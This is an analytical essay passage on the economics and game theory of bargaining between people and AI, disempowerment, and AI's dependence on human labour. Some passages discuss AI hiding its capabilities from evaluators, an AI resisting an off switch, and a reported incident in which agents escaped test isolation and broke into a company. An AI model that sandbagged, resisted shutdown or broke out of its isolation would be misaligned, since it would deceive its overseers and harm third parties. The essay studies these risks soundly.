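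History supports the mechanism, with some qualifications. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's military power was growing. Russia might have calmed them by promising never to press its claims in the Balkans too hard, but Fearon points out that nobody could have enforced such a promise once Russia was stronger. He doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk war. The theory also implies that rising powers should wait, since they will be stronger later. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) objects that weak but rising states do sometimes go to war, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War.

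### Stopping development before it is too late

People might not need a war to prevent the shift in power, because for now they can stop building more capable AI. Mohseni applies the commitment problem to that choice. Suppose today's arrangement gives people 60 and an AI 40. If development continued, the total would grow to 1,000, but the AI would then concede only 10 to people. People would therefore halt development and keep their 60. Both sides would do better under a deal that gave people 100 and the AI 900, and people would continue development if the AI could bind itself to that deal.

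A binding commitment would have to hold a party that might later be clever enough to escape it. The terms would also reflect each side's bargaining power when they made the deal. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while people can still call a halt.

Better alignment makes it unnecessary to halt AI development only if alignment is very high. In one set of calculations, Mohseni varied a future AI's independence and bargaining power, and counted the cases in which people would halt development even though some division of the gains would have been better for both sides. This happened in 65 percent of cases with no alignment and 86 percent with an alignment of 0.8, and it disappeared only at about 0.998. The share rises at first because a partly aligned AI treats people very well while it is weak, so they have more to lose by letting it become strong.

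People would also have to know when to halt. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and continuing is worth 100 to the AI. If evaluators catch 60 percent of attempts to hide capability, an AI that hides can expect to gain 40. It should hide whenever that gain outweighs the drawbacks of hiding. Mohseni finds that, as long as highly capable systems are not too common, all of them would hide, including well-aligned ones that expect to do good by continuing. People would then learn nothing from a test of capability, and catching an AI hiding its capability would not show that it was hostile. Researchers have already shown that language models can underperform on such tests when prompted or trained to. Mohseni advises against any rule that halts an AI for its capability alone.

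### Goldstein on war between people and AI

The philosopher Goldstein, who proposed AI rights with Salib, applies the theory of war directly to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Like their joint paper, it considers moderately powerful AI systems and leaves out much stronger ones, because a conflict with those would be too one-sided to need a theory of war to explain it. His argument is therefore about a transition, which might be short.

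Goldstein thinks that each of the usual obstacles to a peaceful bargain would be worse between people and AI than between states. One obstacle is disagreement about who would win. If people think they have a 0.7 chance of winning a prize of 100, the AI thinks its own chance is 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10, people will want at least 60 to keep the peace and the AI will want at least 50, so no division can satisfy both. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. As Fearon explains, Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing the plans that gave it those chances.

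An AI's strength would be harder to judge than Japan's. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't convert into a chance of winning a cyberwar, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile tools, and so to see no need to bargain. These are convincing reasons to think people would misjudge an AI's strength, but weaker reasons to think the two sides would disagree about it. An AI that knew more about its own abilities than people did might also know how badly people were misjudging them, and could choose to demonstrate those abilities.

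His argument about shifts in power rests on how AI improves. More data and computing power have steadily produced better models, new abilities have sometimes seemed to appear suddenly, and AI that improved AI could speed up this progress. Fast, abrupt changes are dangerous because they leave no time to adjust terms gradually. The evidence for sudden abilities is disputed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the apparent jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improved smoothly when researchers gave partial credit.

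Goldstein's most distinctive point is that when people and an AI bargain over power itself, such as over an off switch, any agreement changes who would win the next dispute. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more. For the same reason, an AI might resist an off switch, and people might refuse to let it improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would shift some power to the AI.

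Powell's work suggests that these two disputes are less alike than they seem. He describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. War is possible only when a single concession abruptly changes the odds of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and both sides care enough about the future, Powell's calculations imply that the chance of winning has to jump by about 25 percentage points to make fighting certain. A working off switch could easily shift the odds that much, while small, agreed steps in self-improvement might not. However, each new demand in Fearon's model is the most the weaker side will accept, so people could keep the peace at every step and still give away most of their power.

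An advantage to whoever strikes first could also prevent a stable peace. Suppose people would win 65 percent of the time if they attacked first, but 40 percent of the time if the AI attacked first. If the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, people need at least 55 to prefer peace to attacking, and the AI needs at least 50, which together exceed the prize. Fearon doubts that this problem often starts wars by itself, but any such advantage leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep. The advantage may be larger in a conflict over computer networks, where an attack can take seconds.

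Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AI systems would be unusually hard to limit once it had begun. Enemies often respect shared boundaries without signing anything, for example by sparing each other's cities or not using poison gas. Economists call these obvious boundaries focal points, and they usually work because each side has something similar to lose. AI systems might have no civilians or territory to protect, and their data centres might be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests deliberately giving AI systems something similar to lose, perhaps a physical territory such as Antarctica, though this would also give them somewhere to build data centres out of human reach. His other proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, more trade, and a place for AI in democratic politics. The limits on growth address the commitment problem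 most directly.

### How well the assumptions hold

Both Goldstein and Mohseni mostly treat AI as one party, but future AI systems may belong to rival companies and pursue different goals. Mohseni finds that if several systems bid for human help, people could get up to *1 − θ* of all resources, where *θ* is AI's independence. That share is half at an independence of 0.5 and a tenth at 0.9. Competition would remove AI's bargaining advantage without making human help more useful. But there might be less competition than one would expect from the number of systems, since copies of one model could act together. Mohseni's model also simplifies people, since only those who control something AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage.

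Goldstein replies that AI systems would not need their own government to fight a war. Most wars today are civil wars, and a loosely organised group can start one. AI systems might vote online, pool money in digital currencies and punish defectors with cyberattacks. He offers no evidence that they would choose to side with one another against people. He would reduce the risk by building systems that think in very different ways and giving each one ties to an existing country. If that worked, a future war might have people and AI on both sides.

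In Mohseni's model, assuming that an AI's goals are insatiable changes how much alignment people need, but not how often trade alone protects them. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values for capability, independence and the model's other quantities. In one set of runs, the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in the other it did not. Trade alone kept people above their baseline in 37 percent of combinations in both sets. An alignment of at least 0.9 was necessary in about 42 percent of combinations in the first set and in none in the second. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. Someone who thinks AI goals will be satiable can reject the demand for near-perfect alignment, but still has to explain what will protect people once trade does not.

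The argument depends mostly on the assumption that independence rises with capability, which Mohseni does not prove. An AI could become superb at mathematics while people still built its chips and repaired its cables. To become fully independent, AI would need to do all the work that people do, including the physical work of making computers. New tasks for people might also keep appearing, in which case AI's independence might never reach 1.

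The threshold also rises as AI makes resources more productive for people. If AI made them 50 times as productive instead of 5 times, people would need only 2 percent of the total to live as well as before. Trade could then protect them until the AI's independence reached 0.98, provided that human labour and institutions could run on that share and the AI did not use its bargaining power to push people below it. Whether an AI outgrows the bargain therefore depends on whether it learns to do without people faster than it reduces the share of resources they need.

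## The case that the lasting conflict is between people

Mohseni's main calculations give people a single share of resources, which leaves out any conflict over how they divide it. In 1950, Wiener worried less about a governing machine than about the people who would use one. Many economists and political writers now share that worry. They think AI has no interests of its own, or none that matter, and that the lasting conflict is between those who control it and everyone else.

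### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is what people do deliberately, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another part, easier to overlook, is that these institutions have always needed human work and thought to run. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because companies need workers.

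Governments have needed people too. Suppose a school place costs $10,000 and leads the pupil to pay $25,000 more in tax later. Even a government that cared nothing for children would pay for it. If machines earned nearly all income, the same school place would bring in almost no extra tax, and the government would make more by spending the $10,000 on a data centre. Voters could still demand schools, but refusing would no longer cost the government money.

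Governments also need police officers and soldiers to enforce their orders, and these people can refuse. If a ruler needs 100,000 of them to put down a protest, paying each one $1 million to stay loyal would cost $100 billion. If 200 people could do the same job by operating an automated force, paying them the same amount each would cost $200 million, and the ruler could choose all of them personally.

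Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Beliefs that badly damaged the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems could keep a belief in circulation by themselves, it could do much more harm to people before it died out.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of human influence that results when machines replace people in all these roles. Competition can cause it without a plot or a sudden takeover. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster one, and a country that relies on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. In the milder version, people grow richer but lose their say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

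Fixing one institution can put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can live without wages, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Pensioners are an obvious counterexample. They do little paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But an election has an effect only if officials, judges and soldiers accept the result, and so far governments have needed all of these people. The example therefore shows that people who are needed can protect people who are not, but it is much weaker evidence about a society in which nobody is needed. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how much of institutions' good behaviour comes from their dependence on people, so their case for the direction of the effect is stronger than any case for its size.

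### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Some governments, most of them oil exporters, live on money their citizens did not earn. Political scientists call these rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues note that when oil pays for the government, people pay less tax and take less part in politics, while rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could have this effect almost everywhere, because governments and companies that got their income from AI would lose their reason to invest in people. Their remedies include developing AI that makes people more capable and spreading it widely.

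The evidence on oil is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that many of these countries had been authoritarian before they had oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and started collecting far more of the profits. If they are right, the effect of AI may depend heavily on who collects its profits.

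Norway had been a democracy for decades before its first big oil discovery in 1969, and it has remained one. It saves most of the government's oil income in a fund now worth roughly $2 trillion. Botswana is a harder test, because prospectors found its first major diamond deposit in 1967, only a year after independence. It has held regular elections ever since, and when the ruling party finally lost one in 2024, it gave up power peacefully. But Botswana also moved the San off their land, so its democracy did not protect everyone equally.

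These countries show that a government can receive large resource revenues and still answer to its voters, especially if the voters had power first. However, both governments still need their people. Norwegians run the oil platforms, the ministries and the army, and taxes on the rest of the economy pay for most public spending. AI that replaced them in all these roles would remove much more of their leverage than oil did.

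### AI that imitates people and AI that extends them

Drago and Laine's remedy assumes that some kinds of AI leave people with more power than others. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) explains why this might be so. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks the goal of imitating people has influenced AI research ever since, and that it is a bad goal. People become easier to replace when AI does what they already do, but if it lets them do something new, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what it produces.

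Suppose a hospital and a diagnostic specialist earn $400,000 a year together. Each could earn $100,000 alone, and they split the gain from working together equally. The table shows what happens if the hospital acquires an AI that can do most of the specialist's job, or one that lets her diagnose diseases she could not detect before.

| | Earned together | Hospital without her | Her share | Hospital's share |
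|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $400,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| AI that imitates her | $400,000 | $280,000 | $110,000 | $290,000 |
| AI that extends her skill | $600,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

The AI that imitates her cuts her pay almost in half, even if the hospital keeps her on and never uses the AI. That AI adds nothing to what she and the hospital earn together, while the other AI adds $200,000. But the hospital gains $90,000 from the AI that imitates her and $100,000 from the other, so it would choose the imitating AI if the other cost $15,000 a year more.

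Brynjolfsson gives several other reasons to expect too much AI that imitates people. A manager can swap a machine into an existing process without redesigning it, and wages are the largest item in most companies' budgets. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. He also thinks this leads them to aim too low, since automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks unlimited clay pots but not modern medicine.

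His argument about knowledge concerns power as well as pay. People who control something a business cannot do without can demand a voice in its decisions. An experienced worker has that kind of control because nobody can take her know-how out of her head. But a company that has recorded that know-how in software can own, copy and sell it.

Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could pay everyone an income, but he thinks recipients would have little power to prevent cuts. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Alaskans could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger payments. The case supports Brynjolfsson's point that such income is insecure, but also shows that political power can sometimes substitute for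 bargaining power at work.

Extending people's abilities protects them only while they still contribute something AI cannot. If the hospital's next AI can make the new diagnoses by itself, the second row of the table applies to the specialist again.

### Whether anyone can steer AI towards helping workers

In July 2026, Brynjolfsson and three other economists organised a public appeal, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, and within days the number was close to 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories ask leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society", as quoted in Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026). The appeal shows that many economists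 want AI to take a different direction, but it is four sentences long and names no particular policy, so they could disagree about how to achieve this.

Daron Acemoglu, a signatory who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, told Fortune (2026) that redirecting technology in this way had been his "bugbear for almost two decades". The Logic reports that he expects people to lose democracy, shared prosperity and jobs if developers achieve AGI. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) blame the current direction on the incentives of companies and developers, the tendency to stay on an established path, and an ideology that favours automation. Their proposals include tax reform, stronger antitrust enforcement and intellectual property rights that protect workers' expertise. Those rights would address Brynjolfsson's worry by letting workers charge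 for the know-how that a company records.

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Narayanan and the economist Gabriel Unger recommend that engineers build "white box" agents, which show the sources, assumptions and intermediate steps behind their work. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents produce finished programs that no programmer can read. Programmers there could accept or reject a program but not improve it, and Unger and Narayanan think AI already puts many other professions in that position. They also want agents to respond quickly, because someone who has to wait 20 minutes for each answer is delegating a task rather than working on it with the AI.

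To build such agents, developers would need detailed records of how lawyers, doctors and scientists work. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records so they can replace people. The same records could be used to support workers or to replace them, so better designs would help workers only if someone had a reason to choose those designs.

The economist Joshua Gans has questioned whether steering AI away from imitating humans would help workers at all. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply to Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu that a machine replacing one person's skill can create opportunities for many others.

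They make the point with a model adapted from Acemoglu. Suppose a job has a hard part and an easy part, and only one worker in three can do the hard part. Each worker can work two hours and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. A skilled worker who spends an hour on each part produces $100, so firms hire only skilled workers and pay them between $40 and $100. The other workers earn $40 each elsewhere.

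Now suppose an AI takes over the hard part, so anyone can spend both hours on the easy part. This would double output to $200 per worker, but suppose dividing the job between a person and a machine wastes 40 percent of that output, leaving $120. If the AI costs $24 per worker and firms compete for workers, all three can earn $96. The skilled worker loses at most $4, and the others gain $56 each. In Acemoglu's version, every worker already has the skill, so the AI doesn't open the job to anyone new, and adopting it lowers wages if it is expensive or if dividing the job wastes too much output.

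Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb illustrate this with London taxi drivers, whose advantage came from spending three or four years memorising the city's streets. Free digital maps replaced that skill and lowered the drivers' pay, but also let almost anyone with a car do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. Cash machines also support Gans's argument, though Mark Esposito and Aurélie Jean, who describe the example in El Financiero, signed the 2026 statement. The machines cut the number of tellers in a typical branch from about 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened many more, and the total number of tellers kept growing for decades.

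These examples are a good reason to judge AI by its effects on workers, not by whether its designers meant it to imitate people. Agrawal, who helped organise the 2026 statement, seems to have kept to this view. In his comment on the statement, he said the outcome depends on how people redesign political and economic systems. An essay in Persuasion argues instead that only markets, not planners, can discover how people and new machines work best together. James Watt's steam engine began as a cheaper way to pump water out of mines and later powered the mills where many women earned their first wages.

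However, the gains in Gans's model depend on firms needing people for the easy part. If a second AI could do that part too, all three workers would again earn only what they could elsewhere. In the taxi example, millions of people gained a source of income, but each has less leverage than a driver who had spent years learning the streets, because they are easier to replace.

### Who has leverage over AI

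Mohseni proves a result that explains why being easy to replace matters so much. Suppose an AI needs copper, and either of two identical regions could supply all of it. Each region had an income of 60 before AI and would have 30 without a deal. If one asks for an income of 50, the other can win the contract by asking for 49, and each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price reaches 30. Both the winner and the loser end up with half their old income, even if the AI would have paid 1,000 rather than go without copper.

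An AI can therefore depend completely on human work while the people who do it have no leverage. Mohseni concludes that leverage requires a chokepoint, meaning control of something the AI cannot get from anyone else. The two regions could create one by agreeing on a joint price, as unionized workers do. They would also be safer if neither could produce enough copper alone, because the AI would then need both. If the regions were not identical and the second would have 40 without a deal, the first could get up to 40, which is still less than it had before AI.

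In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI needs. This elite stays above its no-interaction baseline even with no alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The other 95 percent need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the elite has more bargaining power and loses less in a conflict. If the other 95 percent had the elite's values for both, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The example therefore illustrates that leverage could protect people unevenly, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be.

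An average would hide such a gap. Suppose 100 people each have an income of 10, and AI raises five of them to 300 while the other 95 fall to 5. Average income almost doubles, to 19.75, although 95 people have lost half their income.

The supply chain for AI computing has some chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet light machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. If either stopped work, no other company could quickly take its place. Data centres, by contrast, can be built in the many places that have land and a power supply. More than 30 American states offer them tax breaks, and a town that demands more than its neighbours may lose the project. Electricians and builders who demand more may also lose the work, unless they are scarce or act together.

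Governments can control a chokepoint without owning it. Under pressure from the United States, the Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. Dutch and American voters have some influence over this power through elections, but most people in the world have none. The power may be temporary, since a country that cannot buy the machines has a strong reason to develop its own.

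Mohseni therefore recommends treating control of computing as a question of who benefits as well as of safety. A rule that let a few companies or officials shut down every dangerous AI might protect everyone from the AI, but it would also give those few people leverage that nobody else had. Everyone else would have to rely on their goodwill or find a way to hold them to account.

### Whether the owners stay in control

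The main objection to this view is that it assumes somebody can control AI. If one group of people can, Mohseni's model still applies, but the second party is that group, and alignment measures how much its members care about everyone else. If nobody can, the owners may end up bargaining with the AI as well.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that a small elite could gain power, but they think much of it could pass to AI systems instead. AI might do too much work too quickly for its owners to check, and some systems might in effect own themselves. An owner who approved thousands of decisions a day without understanding them would have only formal control.

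A ruler who replaced 100,000 soldiers with an automated force would no longer need the soldiers' loyalty but would still need the machines to obey. Roman emperors relied on the Praetorian Guard for protection, and in AD 193 the guards murdered the emperor Pertinax and auctioned his throne. The comparison applies only if AI systems can come to act against their operators, which is a separate question about how well training works.

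Making AI perfectly obedient to its owners would answer this objection, but it would make conflict between people more dangerous, because an obedient machine would carry out orders that a soldier might refuse. An AI that refused to help anyone, including its owner, seize power unlawfully would reduce both risks. But owners who wanted that power would have no reason to build such an AI, so someone else would need to be able to force them to.

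## How far AI still depends on people

Neither workers nor owners have much leverage over an AI that doesn't need them. In Mohseni's model, trade protects people only while AI's independence is low enough. Nobody has measured how much of its productivity AI would keep without people. Researchers would have to remove the people and measure what AI still produced, but most studies compare people who have AI with people who don't.

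The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 results a year when people and AI work together, 10 with people alone and 5 with AI alone. AI makes the people ten times as productive, but its independence is only 0.05 (5/100). If AI could produce 80 results alone, its independence would be 0.8 (80/100), but the people would still be ten times as productive with AI as without it.

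### Single tasks

The best evidence on single tasks comes from experiments that tested people, AI systems and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 of these experiments. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Teams also tended to do worse than the better of the two at making decisions, but did relatively well at creating content.

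A team can easily do worse than its better member. For example, an AI might read 90 of 100 scans correctly and a doctor 80. If the doctor overrules the AI on 15 scans and is right about only five of them, the team reads 85 correctly. That is better than the doctor's own score, but the hospital would get more correct readings from the AI alone.

Most of the AI in those experiments was older software that could not generate text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) to find the studies and extract the numbers. They found the same pattern across 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the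 average team did better than about 70 percent of people working alone, but worse than about 64 percent of attempts by whichever was better alone.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, so most of them don't measure how much the AI depended on people. Teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways too. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models were out of date by 2026.

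These experiments show that human help can make the results worse on a task that AI already does better than people. They are much weaker evidence about whole jobs, because the researchers chose the task, gave the AI what it needed and decided what counted as a good answer.

### Programmers and their reviewers

Software companies have gone furthest in handing whole jobs to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. AI came to write about 90 percent of pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

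People at the company reviewed more changes than before, but a smaller share of the total. If the company began with 1,000 changes a month, people reviewed 890 and left 110 unreviewed. At 3,100 changes a month, they would review about 2,100 and leave almost 1,000 unreviewed. The amount of human review more than doubled, but nine times as many changes reached the company's software without it.

The MIT researcher Christian Catalini expects people to be left with the work of checking what AI produces. According to GlobeNewswire's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), he argues that the cost of automating work is falling fast while the cost of having a person verify it is not, since people can only read so quickly. But this gives people leverage only if employers wait for their checks. The company that He and colleagues studied kept pace by bypassing its human reviewers,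 and late in the study it began to let AI approve some changes automatically. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly reports that contributors to open-source software closed most joint human-AI changes without an explicit review.

Neither study can show whether the missing reviews mattered. AI-written changes at the company took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to approval, even after He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the changes. This suggests that reviewers found something to discuss. A company can also stop checking because checking is expensive, and discover the resulting problems later.

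Some employers want people to stay as managers of AI. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that in November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained why he had offered voluntary departures to 60,000 employees, a quarter of the workforce. He wants those who stay to direct agents, and gave the example of a team that builds a "software factory", which then makes the product. This plan would give people a role only as long as they direct agents better than another agent could.

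### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find the same across the whole labour market, and the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. One reading is that AI now does the routine work that companies used to give beginners, while experienced workers still have know-how that AI lacks.

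The finding may have other explanations. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law that year made software development more expensive. These changes would have hurt young programmers even without AI. An earlier version of the study found a similar pattern after leaving out technology companies, which weakens these explanations but doesn't rule them out. The finding also concerns hiring rather than how much companies depend on people. A company that hires fewer beginners may still depend completely on its senior staff, and may come to depend on them more because it is training fewer people to replace them.

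Hanson gives another reason for scepticism in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that if AI had made programmers much more productive, economists would expect total pay for programmers to rise, and it has not noticeably done so. This is a fair challenge to the larger claims about productivity, but as in the example of the legal practice, the effect on total pay depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

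### When groups of agents can replace groups of people

In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that part of the reason AI has not changed employment more may be that researchers test it alone, whereas companies compete as groups. They set out the mathematics in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) and stress there that the results are scenarios, not forecasts.

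In their main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The work needs both skills, so the model uses the harmonic mean, which punishes a weak spot:

*L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)*,

where *a* and *b* are average skill at coding and writing. Either person alone gets 1.8. Together they average 5 at each skill, so they get 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would beat either person in a test and lose to the pair. A second copy of it wouldn't help, because the copy would have the same weaknesses. In a test of 100 people in six subjects, Infobae reports, pairs with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs.

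Competence in the model determines how much each worker produces, while coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims outweigh the benefits of dividing the work. With the numbers Imas and colleagues chose, the best size for a firm is

*1.75 / (1 − c) − 1*,

where *c* is its members' average coordination. At 0.75, roughly the level they give most people, the best size is 6. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. At 1 there is no best size, because every worker added makes the others more productive. They call this the coordination threshold, and think a single giant AI firm could take over a large market once AI passed it.

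People could lose their jobs well before that. In one run, Imas and colleagues hold AI's skills at 4 and slowly raise its coordination from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep working until coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point AI-only firms become cheaper, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. In another run, AI matches the average person, and all 14 people stay employed, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90. Imas concludes that AI will probably affect wages before employment. Steady employment is therefore weak evidence that AI still depends on people as much as it did.

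The dates and sizes of these effects depend on invented numbers, but some evidence supports the claim that AI agents work together badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and others in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

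An incident in July 2026 is harder to classify. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test improvised a message board and exchanged about 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents shared false beliefs about how the test would be scored and did not simply do their assigned work. Still, the agents cooperated on a large scale without being asked to. Agents that cooperate only for their own purposes would be poor employees, but that does not show that they depend on people.

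### Whether an AI buyer would choose a person's offer

People could also lose business even while their work was still useful, if AI systems did the buying and passed over what people sold. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI-AI Bias* by asking language models to choose between items, such as consumer products and academic papers, described by people or by other models. The models mostly favoured the items described by models. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI buyers could discriminate against people in general.

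The effect could be large where many sellers are otherwise equal. If an AI buyer chose the model-written offer 70 percent of the time, a seller who wrote her own would get 30 of every 100 orders instead of 50. She could avoid the loss by having a model write her offer. The experiment therefore shows a disadvantage for people who can't or won't use AI to sell their work, but it doesn't show that an AI buyer would choose a machine over a person to do the job.

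A model might prefer its own writing, or model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. This helps sellers slightly, because they would not have to guess which model the buyer uses. However, the original results come largely from text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may behave differently. Critics have also questioned the datasets and the human judges.

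### AI that does AI research

AI's dependence on people could end fastest through AI research, because an AI that could improve itself might soon learn to do other jobs. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised what Claude led. The figure shows a rapid change in who does the research, but nobody tested how much of that work Claude could lead without supervision.

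In the same month, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks. For example, if agents completed 60 out of 100 tasks and people helped with 33 of those, the agents would have completed only 27 without help.

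Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to removing people from the research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computers for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

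The agents' main weakness was judgment. They proposed ideas much like those in the original papers but tested them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent. A second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

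Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Both companies have also released stronger models since. The experiment is still the best available evidence of what happens when researchers give an AI a question and let it work alone. In mid-2026, the result was competent programming and poor research.

More recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.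 Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

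Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, reporting in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. But even if the staff were right, the company could be only twice as fast. If a fraction *p* of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

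*1 / (1 − p + p/12)*.

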